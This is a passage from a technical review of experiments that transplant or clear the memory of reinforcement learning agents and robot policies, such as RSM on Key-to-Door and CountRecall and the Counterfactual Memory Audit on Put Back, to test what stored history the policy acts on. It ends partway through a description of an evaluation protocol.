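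Removing the penalty from the predictive agent produced the reverse asymmetry on this task. The error was 24.4 from the bottleneck to the optimal agent and 2.64 in the other direction. A state that merges histories the optimal agent separates gives this pattern, as did the network that stored only arm 1's counts.

Kuo and colleagues also argue that a better summary helps agents generalise. After training on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% listening accuracy, the predictive agent scored −15.9 and RL² scored −25.6 when accuracy rose to 80%. But RL² had already failed to reach the optimal return on the training task, so its lower score may reflect a weaker policy.

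### When the learned map does the work

A flexible map between states can perform calculations that neither machine performs. Mikulik and colleagues found this problem in their bandit results, where even untrained networks translated to the optimal agent with low state dissimilarity. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network tends to send every history to a different state, so its state amounts to a scrambled record of that history. The map can then learn to unscramble the record and do the counting itself.

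*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies transplants in which a learned, reversible map first rearranges a network's internal state, as the rotation did in the counting networks, but the map need not be linear. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that different inputs always lead to different internal states, as in the reservoir.

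The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. The accompanying experiments show that it often can. On a task of comparing pairs of vectors, transplants in a randomly initialised network matched the chosen algorithm more than 80% of the time. In randomly initialised language models that could not work out which of two people receives an object, transplants still matched a simple algorithm for that task 100% of the time.

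A flexible map helps much more when mapping from the network's state to the optimal agent's than in reverse. It can extract counts from a full record of the history, so a network state that only records the history can look like a good summary. It can't recover the order of events from counts, because identical inputs always give identical outputs. Low error from the optimal agent to the network is therefore harder to attribute to the map's flexibility, but a network whose state barely changed would also achieve it, so the test requires low error in both directions.

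Another check is to compare outputs as well as states. The untrained network's record may contain the counts, but its own decoder can't use them, so its predictions won't match the optimal agent's. Both groups of researchers therefore report untrained networks alongside trained ones. They also test their maps on new episodes, but a map that had learned to count would pass that test too.

The most direct remedy is to restrict the map. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) allows only a linear map plus a constant, and finds that trained recurrent networks match the known belief states with much lower error than random ones. This restriction can be too strict, since a network may store a variable in a form that no linear map can read. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the map's complexity, but their results suggest reporting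 accuracy at several levels. For a language model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect matches throughout training, but a linear map came close only once training was complete, so training had evidently made the variable easier to read.

Another approach is to measure how much information the state and the belief share, without fitting a translation between them. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) did this for agents in T-mazes and a navigation task. A scrambled recording of the history can also share a lot of information with the belief, so a high value alone would prove little. But during training, the shared information rose for variables that mattered to control and fell for variables that didn't. The fall suggests that the networks were discarding irrelevant history, which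 a recording would have kept.

### States that outlive the weights

Without a map between networks, a state is meaningful only to the network that reads it. If one network stores a success as +1 and another stores it as −1, copying the number between them reverses its meaning. The same mismatch can arise between earlier and later versions of a single network. R2D2, a 2019 reinforcement learning agent for Atari games, saves recurrent states with its past experience, and later versions of the network start from those states when they replay it. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, calls this problem recurrent state staleness and develops a training strategy partly to address it. How much staleness matters depends on how far the weights have moved. When *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gave a language model recurrent states and attention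 records from ten updates earlier, the model's predictions changed only slightly, and each kind of stored state contributed about half of the change. *CacheReforge* (2026) found a much larger effect in another model after 32 updates to its small add-on weights. The updates raised the model's score from 53.8% to 58.8% when it reprocessed its input, but only to 54.8% when it read attention records computed with the old weights.

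## A reinforcement learning agent given another task's summary

A transplant avoids mismatched weights if the donor and recipient are runs of the same frozen network. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026) does this with an agent called Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), a small transformer that adapts to each new task without changing its weights. Its memory therefore has to hold what it learns about the task. The researchers swapped that memory between tasks and checked the agent's behaviour against specific facts about the donor's task.

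### What crosses a boundary

RSM divides its experience into segments of 32 steps. It keeps a record of each step in a buffer and can attend to every record from the current segment. It also carries a summary of all earlier segments in four vectors of 256 numbers each. When the buffer is full and another step arrives, the network writes a new summary and clears the buffer.

Write *Z* for the summary at the start of a segment and *x*₁, …, *x*₃₂ for the segment's records. The network computes *m*ᵢ, the representation that determines the action at step *i*, and the next summary *Z*′ as follows:

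*m*ᵢ = *R*(*Z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ)

*Z*′ = *P*(*W*(*Z*, *x*₁, …, *x*₃₂)).

*R* and *W* are outputs of the same three-layer transformer at different positions. The positions that produce *W* come after all the records, so they can read the whole segment but can't affect any action in it. *P* is a learned linear map plus a constant. The second equation has the form of the update condition, with a segment of 32 steps instead of a single input. Unlike an ordinary transformer, RSM can't reread old records, because it has deleted them.

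The summary is the only learned carrier of earlier experience across the boundary. A few other things do survive:

- The weights, which are the same in every task.
- A count of completed segments, which the policy doesn't read. (A second counter, for filled buffer slots, restarts.)
- The last action and reward, because each new record includes them alongside the current observation.
- The state of the environment, such as the agent's position and whether it is holding a key.

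Replacing the summary at a boundary therefore replaces almost everything the agent remembers, so within the network the summary is almost guaranteed to pass the sufficiency test. The experiment can still show which facts in the summary the policy acts on and how the agent responds when those facts are wrong.

RSM also performs well enough that its memory is worth testing. The table compares RSM with a transformer that keeps its full history and with a version of RSM trained from scratch with its summary reset at every boundary.

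| Agent | Key-to-Door, doors in 500 steps | CountRecall, correct answers | T-Maze, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 29.1 | 98.9% | 100% |
| Full-history transformer | 27.4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| RSM trained without memory | 2.0 | 68.0% | 51.4% |

RSM correctly answers 98.6% of CountRecall questions that depend on evidence no longer in the buffer, and the full-history transformer correctly answers 99.8%. The old evidence can reach RSM's policy only through the summary, so these scores are good evidence that the summary is close to sufficient for that task.

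### Sending the agent to the wrong key

In Key-to-Door, an agent searches a dark room of 8 by 8 cells for a key and then a door. It sees its position, whether it holds the key, and a clock for the current attempt. An attempt lasts at most 50 actions, after which the agent starts again in the same room. The key and door stay in place for the whole 500-step task, so an agent that remembers their locations can go straight to them.

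The researchers intervened before step 257, at the end of the eighth segment. They replaced each task's summary with a different task's summary from the same boundary, then let the agent continue and rewrite its summary as usual. In a control run, they inserted the initial summary that every task starts with. They evaluated three separately trained networks on 256 tasks that the agent had not seen in training, and swapped summaries only between tasks run by the same network.

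On the next attempt, the agent visited the donor's key cell far more often than it did with its own summary or the cleared one. Nothing in the recipient's room marks that cell, and if keys are equally likely to be anywhere, two tasks share a key cell less than 2% of the time. An agent searching an unfamiliar room will sometimes cross the cell by accident. The cleared run shows how often that happens, so the visits beyond that rate must come from the donor's summary.

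The transplanted agent also completed fewer doors than the cleared agent over the rest of the task. Both had lost their knowledge of the room, so the difference between them measures the harm the donor's content did.

The summary also holds the door's position, though a linear probe recovers it less well than the key's. A wrong door location may explain some of the agent's failures to reach the door, but the test counted only visits to the key cell. The paper doesn't report a swap between episodes that have the key in the same cell but differ in other ways, such as the door's position. Such a swap would show whether the agent still goes straight to the key when the rest of the summary comes from another room.

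### Giving the agent the wrong count

CountRecall comes from POPGym, a set of memory tasks by Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023). In the version used here, the agent sees 104 cards one at a time, each belonging to one of four categories. At every step, it must say how many cards of a given category have appeared so far, for a total of 103 answers.

The researchers swapped summaries after question 64. As in the two-bit task, the correct prediction after the swap combines the donor's past with the recipient's later cards. Suppose the donor had seen 14 cards of one category before the swap and the recipient had seen 18. If three more then appear in the recipient's episode, the actual total is 21, but the correct prediction from the donor's summary is 17.

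Until the next rewrite of its summary, the agent's answers matched the counts implied by the donor's summary rather than the true counts. This is a more precise result than a visit to a cell, because confusion alone wouldn't explain errors that exactly equal the difference between two card streams. However, an answer can't distinguish the two histories when their counts are equal. If the deck has 26 cards in each category, two tasks will have the same count for a given category after 64 cards about 13% of the time.

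The agent also cannot detect the swap from its summary alone. Both tasks have dealt the same number of cards by question 64, so the donor's four counts add up to the right total.

The two tasks test different kinds of recovery. In Key-to-Door, the agent can discover that its memory is wrong when it goes to the cell and gets no key, and can then search the room again. In CountRecall, the early cards never reappear, so an agent with the wrong counts can keep adding new cards correctly and still give wrong answers until the end.

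### Whether later experience corrects the memory

The agent recovered poorly in Key-to-Door even though it could search again. The effect persisted across the seven rewrites that remained after the swap. Even the first visit may have come after a rewrite, since an attempt can last longer than a segment.

A similar problem arises without any transplant. In longer runs, the researchers moved the key and door every 500 steps and let the agent keep its memory. RSM completed at least one door in only 34% of the new layouts. The version trained without memory did so in 72%, after about 270 steps on average, but couldn't repeat its success. Once RSM found the new door, it returned to it at about its usual rate, so it still averaged 9.4 doors per layout, compared with at most 1.9 for the other agents in the main comparison.

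The researchers suspect that old information biased the search, but this experiment can't identify which information. A stored key location is a likely candidate, because the transplant shows that one can send the agent to the wrong cell. Training may explain why the agent is slow to discard such a location. The layout never changed during a training task, so a location the agent had found was always worth keeping.

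The rule for rewriting the summary also matters. One variant of RSM adds each new write to the old summary instead of replacing it:

*Z*′ = *Z* + *P*(*W*).

It matched RSM on an unchanging Key-to-Door layout but averaged only 1.8 doors on new layouts. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that benchmarks have mostly tested whether agents retain information rather than whether they can rewrite it.

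In CountRecall, the next rewrite of the summary moved the answers away from the donor's counts and partly towards the true ones. The only new evidence about the early cards was the reward, which is positive for a correct count and negative for a wrong one (*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, 2025). RSM's records include its previous answer and the resulting reward, so the network that writes the next summary receives information about which answers failed.

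The agent can in principle learn the count from its rewards. A wrong answer rules out one value, and a correct answer reveals the whole count, which the agent can then update as new cards arrive. The version trained without memory probably does this, since it answers 53.8% of questions about old evidence correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing from the number of cards dealt when the deck is evenly divided.

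Normal RSM doesn't seem to use rewards this way within a segment, since its answers followed the donor until the rewrite. There is also little evidence for what happened after the rewrite, which comes after question 96 and leaves seven questions in each task. Hiding the rewards after the swap would show whether they caused the shift towards the true counts.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested the role of later updates more directly by preventing them. It used Disco103, a learned rule for training other agents. Disco103 has a recurrent state that accumulates while an agent trains. Luo took this state from a run with rewards multiplied by 1,000 and put it into a new run with rewards divided by 1,000. On a simple catching game, where a random policy scores 0 and an oracle scores 1, the new agent scored 0.531 when the imported state could change normally and 0.017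 when Luo reset it to its imported value after every update.

Holding the state fixed did no harm by itself. With a donor from the same reward scale, the scores were 0.897 when the state could change and 0.933 when it couldn't. Later updates therefore corrected much of the mismatch, but the agent with the unsuitable donor still finished with a much lower score.

### Clearing the summary and blocking access to it

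The RSM experiments also included interventions that need no donor. In one, resetting the summary at every boundary removed its benefit on all four tasks and in all three trained networks. On the T-Maze, the agent with the reset summary did no better than one that always turns the same way.

On CountRecall, the cleared agent did much worse than the version trained without memory, even though both start every segment with an initial summary and an empty buffer. In normal RSM, the initial summary appears only at the start of a task, before the agent has seen any cards, so having it halfway through the deck is an unnatural combination of the kind discussed earlier. The version trained without memory encounters this combination in every task and has learned to work around it.

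MazeRunner, the fourth task, supports this explanation. The agent has to reach three goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls. On one maze repeated for 4,000 steps, RSM reached 26.6 goals in the last 500 steps, and the version trained without memory reached 19.2. When the researchers cleared RSM's summary at every boundary, its score fell well below 19.2, but when they cleared it only at the start of each attempt, RSM reached 22.2. Each MazeRunner training task consists of a single attempt, so in training the agent saw an initial summary only at the start of an attempt.

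A cleared agent's score can therefore exaggerate how much a task depends on memory, because it measures how much this policy relies on its summary, including any disruption from an unfamiliar reset. The separately trained version better shows what an agent can achieve without the summary.

The researchers also left the summary in place but reduced the policy's attention to it by subtracting a number *β* from the attention scores of the four summary vectors. Performance fell as *β* increased. With *β* set to infinity, which blocks access completely, RSM dropped to the level of the version trained without memory on Key-to-Door and below it on CountRecall. Blocking earlier records in the buffer lowered performance about as much, so the policy uses both memories.

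Blocking and clearing the summary both show that the policy depends on it, but not which information the policy uses. The score would fall even if the summary held only a general signal that the policy needs to function, with no key location or card count. The transplant rules this out, because the agent visits the donor's key cell and gives answers that match the donor's counts.

### Robots that start with an old state

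Experiments with robot policies show that results are harder to interpret when success is the only measurement. In *MemBodied*, Pala, Majumder and colleagues (2026) built a policy with two memories. One is a set of matrices that changes after each batch of actions, and the other, called the anchor, is a compressed version of the episode's first camera images. Both normally reset between episodes. In an exploratory test, the researchers reset only the anchor and let the matrices carry over.

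Mean success across five tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. The success rate fell in four tasks and rose from 22% to 28% in the fifth, which required trying different orders of coloured blocks. With 50 rollouts per task, that rise represents only three extra successes.

One of the other tasks shows why the fall is ambiguous. A block starts on one of four pads. The robot has to carry it to the centre, press a button and then put it back where it started. Success fell from 40% to 18%. Suppose the robot never fumbled and the starting pad were random. There are at least two ways in which an old memory could harm it:

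| Effect of the old memory | Success | Returns to the previous episode's pad |
|---|---|---|
| The robot trusts the pad stored in the previous episode | 25% | 100% |
| The robot becomes confused and chooses a pad at random | 25% | 25% |

The success rates are identical because a robot that relies on the old memory still succeeds when the two episodes happen to use the same pad. Only the second measurement can show whether the matrices carried the old location. Pala and colleagues inspected return locations by hand in their ordinary rollouts but reported only success for the carry-over test.

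The old matrices could plausibly have confused the policy. It was trained on sequences of 8 to 18 calls, each starting from a fresh memory. Matrices carried across several episodes go through many more updates, so they may reach values that the policy never learned to read. The reset anchor also makes the result harder to interpret, because it still gives the robot a correct view of the starting scene. The old matrices might have had a larger effect without that view.

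Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RecastVLA*, controlled where the old state came from. Their policy stores its memory in the weights of a small network, which it updates after generating each batch of actions. For each of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, they compared four conditions with the same trained policy, starting scenes and random seeds. In two conditions, the robot began with the final memory from a complete episode of another task, then updated it normally. The other task was either from the same group, such as pouring or stacking, or from a different one.

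| Memory at the start | Later updates | Success | Share of time limit used in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | normal | 72.4% | 30% |
| Initial | reset before every call | 67.7% | 30% |
| From a similar task | normal | 74.6% | 29% |
| From a different kind of task | normal | 60.4% | 48% |

Starting with memory from an unrelated task was worse than keeping no memory, while starting with memory from a similar task helped slightly. Both memories were imported by the same procedure, so the 14-point gap between them must depend at least partly on their source. Normal updates during the new episode did not fully undo the harm from the unrelated memory.

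These scores still don't show what the imported memory contains. After an episode of stacking blocks, the memory might make the robot begin stacking movements when it should be lifting a bottle, or it might distort all of the robot's movements without favouring any task. Either would lower success and slow the trials that eventually succeed. Counting how often the robot begins the donor task's movements would help to distinguish the two, as counting visits to the donor's key cell did for RSM.

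## Robot policies given another episode's history

In the carry-over test on *Put Back*, where the robot must return a block to whichever of four pads the block started on, low success could have meant that the robot relied on an old memory or that the memory disrupted its actions. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (September 2026) also uses *Put Back*, as its main test, and records which pad the robot goes to as well as whether it succeeds. The starting pad is empty when the robot has to return the block, so the camera image doesn't show where the block belongs.

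The researchers call their method the Counterfactual Memory Audit. In one kind of experiment, they construct two pasts that lead to an identical present and compare the single decision the policy makes after each. In the other, they replace a robot's history partway through an ordinary run and follow the run to its end. The same policy appears unreliable in the first kind of experiment and appears to follow its memory almost perfectly in the second.

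### Two pasts and one present

The researchers construct a pair of histories by using the task's own scripted motions to carry a block from pad 0 in one and from a different pad, for example pad 2, in the other. The policy's memory updates normally during both histories. Both then reach the same scene, with both candidate pads empty.

The researchers check that every input except memory is identical and drop any pair that fails. They apply this rule without looking at the policy's actions, so they can't favour pairs that give a particular result. They then query the frozen policy once with each memory, using the same random seed, and score both actions against both pads.

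The test needs a current observation that isn't enough to determine the right action, because otherwise the policy may have no use for its history. Liao and Cao (2026, *Present but Not Remembered*) examined frozen robot models and found that the stored history contained almost nothing beyond what the current frame showed. The history affected actions only when the models lost nearly all of that frame.

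The audit covers two policies. *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, Mem-0, alongside a set of memory tasks. Mem-0 keeps a window of recent compressed images, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives. It also keeps an *anchor*, one compressed image from the start of the current subtask. Put Back counts as a single subtask, so the anchor shows the block on its original pad for the whole episode. Without the anchor, success fell from 90% to 35% on Put Back and from 67% to 15% on *Swap*, where the robot exchanges two blocks.

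The second policy is *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It stores a three-dimensional scan of the initial scene, as well as views of that scene, of the two latest keyframes (the moments at which it chooses its next pose) and of some earlier keyframes that a small network selects. BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 100 Put Back episodes, while its memory-free version succeeded in one. Guessing among the four pads would succeed about 25 times, so the memory-free version must have had some other difficulty, perhaps in telling whether it had already pressed the button.

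### Four measures of one decision

*Sensitivity* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sequences of actions. A positive value shows that memory changed the actions, but the robot may still have approached the same pad along a slightly different path.

*Warranted choice* records whether the robot moves towards the pad that its memory implies. For Put Back, the researchers measure the block's progress towards each pad while the robot carries out one chunk of actions, and divide by the distance between the pads. The robot has chosen a pad if its progress towards that pad is greater by more than 0.05. The score *Y* is +1 for the right pad, −1 for the wrong one and 0 if neither is far enough ahead. Write *A*₀ and *A*₁ for the actions under the two memories, and *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ for the scores when pad 0 or pad 1 is correct. The choice score is

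*F* = average of ½[*Y*₀(*A*₀) + *Y*₁(*A*₁)].

If the robot makes six correct decisions, three wrong ones and one ambiguous one, *F* is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3. *F* also equals twice the correct share plus the ambiguous share minus one, which here is 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.3.

*F* is zero for a robot that goes to the same pad with either memory, because it is right once and wrong once. *F* is also zero for a robot that hardly moves. The researchers therefore report the correct and ambiguous shares alongside *F*. The correct share is a donor-following rate, measured with each memory in turn as the donor.

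*Physical value* measures how much further the robot gets with the right memory than with the wrong one. If *V*₀ and *V*₁ are the progress towards pads 0 and 1,

*U* = average of ½[*V*₀(*A*₀) − *V*₀(*A*₁) + *V*₁(*A*₁) − *V*₁(*A*₀)].

For example, suppose the memory of pad 0 leads to progress of 0.30 towards pad 0 and 0.05 towards pad 1, and the memory of pad 1 leads to 0.10 and 0.25. *U* is then ½[(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.25 − 0.05)], or 0.20. The subtraction cancels any progress that the robot makes regardless of which memory it has.

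*Reliability* is the strictest measure. A pair is fully reliable only if the robot chooses correctly with both memories under every random seed. In Put Back, with two memories and three seeds, all six choices must be correct.

To check the scoring, the researchers ran a controller that knew the correct pad, and it got a perfect *F* of 1 on 48 pairs.

### Changed actions and unchanged choices

The table shows Mem-0's results on the constructed pairs.

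| Measure | Put Back | Swap, later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Choice score *F* | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical value *U* | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In Put Back, the values of *F* and the correct share imply that about 7% of choices were ambiguous and 20% were wrong. If these failures were independent and equally likely in every pair, about 15% of pairs (0.729⁶), or ten, would have been fully reliable. In fact 20 were, so the failures must be concentrated in certain pairs.

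Mem-0's low reliability seems to come mostly from pad 3. The robot chose correctly only 11.5% of the time when its memory implied pad 3, compared with 86.5 to 97.9% for the other three pads. If each pad appears equally often, half of the 64 pairs include pad 3 and are almost certain to be unreliable. In the other 32, the robot would choose correctly about 93% of the time, and six independent choices would all be correct in about 66% of pairs. That predicts 21 reliable pairs, compared with the actual 20.

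The cause of that problem is unknown, because the researchers never varied the pad's location independently. The memory might represent pad 3 poorly, or the policy might begin most returns by moving away from it. Mem-0 completed Put Back in all 20 of its qualification runs. If the starting pad was random, those runs almost certainly included pad 3, so the policy can evidently reach it eventually.

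In Swap, the robot switches the positions of two identical blocks on three pads, using the empty pad as temporary space, and then presses a button. The later decision comes after the robot has picked up a block but before it chooses a pad. Changing the memory altered the action about as much as in Put Back, but the robot always headed for the same pad. It scored 50% because, like the agent that always turns left, it made the same choice every time.

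Mem-0 had nevertheless completed Swap in 19 of 20 qualification runs. Ordinary runs may contain other clues that are lost when the present is made identical, or the policy may not normally encounter the constructed present. The researchers could not reproduce the 24 pairs exactly in ordinary runs. They looked for the audited type of decision in 96 untreated episodes and found it in 86, of which 52 were correct, 12 wrong and 22 ambiguous. The Swap result therefore shows that memory did not determine the choice at these particular presents, but it does not show that Mem-0 does the whole task without memory.

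### Replacing the history during an ordinary run

In the second kind of experiment, the researchers wait for a predefined event in an ordinary Put Back run. They then replace the history with one from an episode in which the block started on a different pad, leaving the current input and everything outside the declared memory unchanged. The run then continues normally. They count the robot as *committed* to a pad if it makes a sustained approach to that pad and the rest of the run confirms the choice.

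Given the donor's history, each policy committed to the donor's pad in all 48 continuations. None succeeded, because the donor's pad is the wrong one for the recipient. In the sham transplant, which rebuilt the recipient's own history, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 48 continuations and Mem-0 in 47. In its one failure, Mem-0 committed to the correct pad but didn't complete the placement.

In a separate group of Mem-0 runs, the policy succeeded in 5 of 24 runs when its memory was cleared after an early event and 6 of 24 when it was cleared after a later one, about what choosing randomly among four pads would give. Compared with clearing, the donor's history raised the share of runs whose first sustained movement was towards the donor's pad by 58 percentage points at the early event and 67 at the later one. As with RSM, this increase suggests that the content of the donor's history influenced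 the movement.

Other details of the history might also affect the robot's choice, so the researchers ran an irrelevant-history control with 48 constructed pairs of histories. For each starting pad, they made two histories with mirror-image detours but the same number of memory updates and the same final scene. The robot chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other.

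A small measured difference like this could hide a larger true effect if the test were imprecise. The researchers therefore set limits in advance, 10 percentage points for choice and 0.05 for physical value, and required the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within them. It did, though a mirrored detour is a mild disturbance. Other policies can be far more sensitive to irrelevant changes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports one policy for which swaps between episodes with the same fact, and tiny numerical changes, altered almost as many outcomes as swaps that changed the fact.

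### Early movements can hide a later choice

The result depends heavily on when the researchers measure the choice. At the early event, every window they tried gave an ambiguous reading, but all 24 Mem-0 continuations with each history later committed to the pad that history implied. When they intervened later, as the robot grasped the block at the centre, 21 of 24 readings already matched the history.

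The ambiguous early result in Put Back is unsurprising, as it was in the corridor, because the robot's first movements are the same wherever the block started. Early decisions in Swap and a third task, Rearrange, were also completely ambiguous, even though memory changed the actions.

BridgeVLA++ shows the largest gap. At the constructed present, changing its history altered its actions, but all 96 outcomes were ambiguous and the physical value was close to zero (−0.0026). In ordinary runs, the same policy committed to the donor's pad every time.

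Timing may also explain part of the difference between Mem-0's 73% correct choices at the constructed present and its perfect commitment in ordinary runs. The 73% figure comes from a single chunk of actions. In an ordinary run, the policy queries its memory again after each chunk, so a movement in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily determine where the block ends up. But the constructed audit gave similar results for five chunk lengths, from 5 to 30 commands, so slightly more time would not have been enough. The scenes and pairs also differed between the two experiments, and no comparison changes only the length of the continuation.

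A final commitment can therefore come from a policy that often starts in the wrong direction. That may be harmless if the robot can correct itself, but the single-decision measure would be more relevant for a robot that is pouring a liquid or making any other movement it can't undo.

### What 48 of 48 supports

The 48 continuations for each policy are not 48 independent tests. BridgeVLA++ was tested on 24 pairs, each run in both directions. Mem-0 was tested on only 12 pairs, each run in both directions with two random seeds. Continuations from one pair share the same scenes and histories, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that repeated robot trials in one session add little evidence if they are highly correlated.

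If a robot follows the donor with probability *p*, it does so in *n* independent tests out of *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* for which this equals 0.05:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 1 − 3/*n*.

A two-sided interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 and gives a slightly lower bound.

| Independent units, all following the donor | One-sided 95% bound | Two-sided 95% bound |
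|---|---|---|
| 48 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| 24 | 88.3% | 85.8% |
| 12 | 77.9% | 73.5% |

If each pair counts as one unit, the data support a rate of at least 88% for BridgeVLA++ and 78% for Mem-0. These bounds are for the share of pairs in which every continuation follows the donor, but they also hold for the share of individual continuations that do so, which can't be lower. They may be too cautious, since two directions of the same pair probably provide more evidence than one. But with no failures, there is no way to estimate from the data how strongly the continuations within a pair are correlated.

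The researchers calculate their main intervals by resampling their pairs 10,000 times, but if every pair succeeded, every resample gives 100% and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same problem for intervals based on the normal distribution. In their simulations, both resampled and normal-based intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 12 successes in 12, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is 75.8%, between the two exact bounds in the table.

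Even the lower bound for Mem-0, 78%, is strong evidence that the history influences which pad the robot chooses, since a robot choosing among the four pads at random would reach the donor's pad about 25% of the time. It is much weaker evidence that nothing outside the history ever influences the choice. If a side channel overrode the memory in 10% of pairs, a test of 12 pairs would miss it 28% of the time.

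The same calculation applies to the Swap result. The pad didn't change in any of the 24 pairs, but the true share of pairs in which memory changes the choice could still be as high as 12%. All these bounds assume that future pairs resemble the ones tested. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that such a bound doesn't establish that a robot will behave the same way in different conditions.

### The bank, its counters and its stream

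The researchers call Mem-0's stored images its bank. In the ordinary runs, they replaced the bank together with its counters and stream, so the 48 commitments are evidence about the three as a unit. They limit their interpretation to this unit, their declared carrier.

The carrier makes up most of Mem-0's memory. The policy calculates each action from the current image, joint positions, instruction, anchor and recent window. The recipient was therefore almost certain to behave as the donor would have in the same scene, as with any transplant of nearly the whole internal state. But the experiment could still have failed, because the memory might not have held the starting pad, or the recipient's scene and arm position might have determined the choice. The commitments to the donor's pad are evidence against both possibilities.

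If the robot takes longer to fetch a block from a distant pad, a counter of memory updates could indirectly identify the pad where the block started. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the robot still chose the correct pad about three times in four in the constructed experiments, where the clocks were equal in every pair and the two detours had equal update counts.

A direct test would transplant the bank and leave the recipient's counters and stream in place, then do the reverse. This could create a mismatch like the checksum agent's, such as a counter that doesn't match the number of stored images. A failure might then come from the mismatch, but a pass would be good evidence that the bank alone carries the information about the pad. Similarly, BridgeVLA++ records the initial scene both as ordinary views and as a three-dimensional scan, so replacing its whole history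 can't show which of the two the choice depends on.

In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that adds several seasonings in turn, so it has to remember which ones it has already added. They held the policy's memory query fixed and swapped only the stored trace relevant to the next choice. The choice followed the swapped trace 87% of the time, compared with 93% for unedited memory. The rate fell to 40% when they removed the relevant trace but stayed at 90% when they removed irrelevant ones. Editing individual traces shows where the memory stores this information more precisely than replacing a whole bank does. But they didn't test pairs of complete histories verified to end in an identical present, or report whether each pair worked in both directions.

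The audit also isolates one part of Mem-0's bank, the original anchor, by restoring it instead of transplanting it. The anchor takes up 4,096 bytes, about 3% of the bank. The researchers cleared the whole bank during a Swap episode, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then put back only the anchor. They compared this with rebuilding the full bank and with restoring nothing, using the same 36 episodes for all three conditions.

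| Condition | Successes out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No fault | 26 |
| Bank cleared, nothing restored | 6 |
| Bank cleared, anchor restored | 20 |
| Bank cleared, full bank rebuilt | 20 |

Restoring the anchor turned 15 failures into successes and one success into a failure. The success rate rose by 38.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 27.8 to 50.0.

Restoring the anchor alone tied with restoring the full bank because the window had already refilled with 30 real observations by the time of the restoration. The damaged bank therefore differed from a rebuilt one only in its anchor. Putting the anchor back made the two banks identical, and the robots then behaved identically in the tested comparisons. The gain over restoring nothing came from the anchor alone, without any change to the counters, the stream or the recent images. The tie doesn't show that the recent window is unimportant.

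After the fault, Mem-0 stores a new anchor from the first image it receives, so the six successes without restoration don't measure performance without an anchor. The new anchor records a half-finished scene as the starting arrangement, which could be worse than having no anchor. The six successes that neither restoration recovered may have been lost because of moves the robot had already made while its memory was wrong.

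These results also qualify the finding that memory never changed the chosen pad in the later Swap decision. The anchor matters somewhere in the task, and inserting only a donor's anchor at different stages could show where.

### The audit on a physical robot

The researchers retrained Mem-0 for a physical two-armed robot and repeated the audit on Put Back and on *Repick*, in which the robot has to select an object it saw lifted earlier. They used eight pairs for each task, with two histories and two random seeds, giving 32 executions.

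| Outcome | Put Back | Repick |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the correct target | 6 | 8 |
| Selected the wrong target | 6 | 6 |
| Made no clear selection | 19 | 17 |
| Mixed or other | 1 | 1 |
| Full success | 4 | 5 |

In most executions, the robot never made a clear selection. When it did, it chose correctly in 6 of 12 Put Back executions and 8 of 14 Repick executions, which is little evidence that memory guided the choice. Five of the nine Put Back manipulations it completed ended at the wrong target.

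No pair was correct in all four executions, which is expected from the low success rate alone. If each Put Back execution had an independent 6-in-32 chance of selecting the right target, all four would be right in about one pair in 800.

The movements were also noisy. Changing the random seed altered the joint positions by 0.0674 radians on average, about nine times the 0.0076 radians from swapping the memory. With the seed fixed, swapping the memory in Put Back changed the direction of movement to match the new history in only 3 of 16 comparisons. The direction stayed the same in nine and changed the opposite way in three.

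Recalculating the policy's output from saved inputs reproduced its actions exactly, but running the robot again from the same physical start did not reproduce its direction of movement. A change of direction in a single physical comparison could therefore come from the robot or its surroundings rather than the policy's memory. Repeated sham transplants on the hardware would show how often that happens.

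The policy may also be too unskilled for this test to reveal much about its memory, because a trial in which the robot drops the block before reaching a pad doesn't show which pad it remembered. In their own physical trials, Chen and colleagues measured 17.5% success for Mem-0 on Put Back over 40 attempts, and they attribute most of its failures across three tasks to imprecise handling of the blocks.

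## Robot memory swaps with no clear effect of the stored fact

A changed outcome after a memory swap is weak evidence that the stored fact mattered when chance affects the robot's movements more than the swap does, as in the physical trials of Put Back. In October 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* introduced the Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol, which addresses this problem by comparing swaps that change a fact with swaps that keep it.

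### Four versions of one run

The protocol takes an ordinary run and repeats it with the same starting scene and random seed under four conditions:

- An exact repeat changes nothing. If outcomes differ anyway, the setup is not repeatable.
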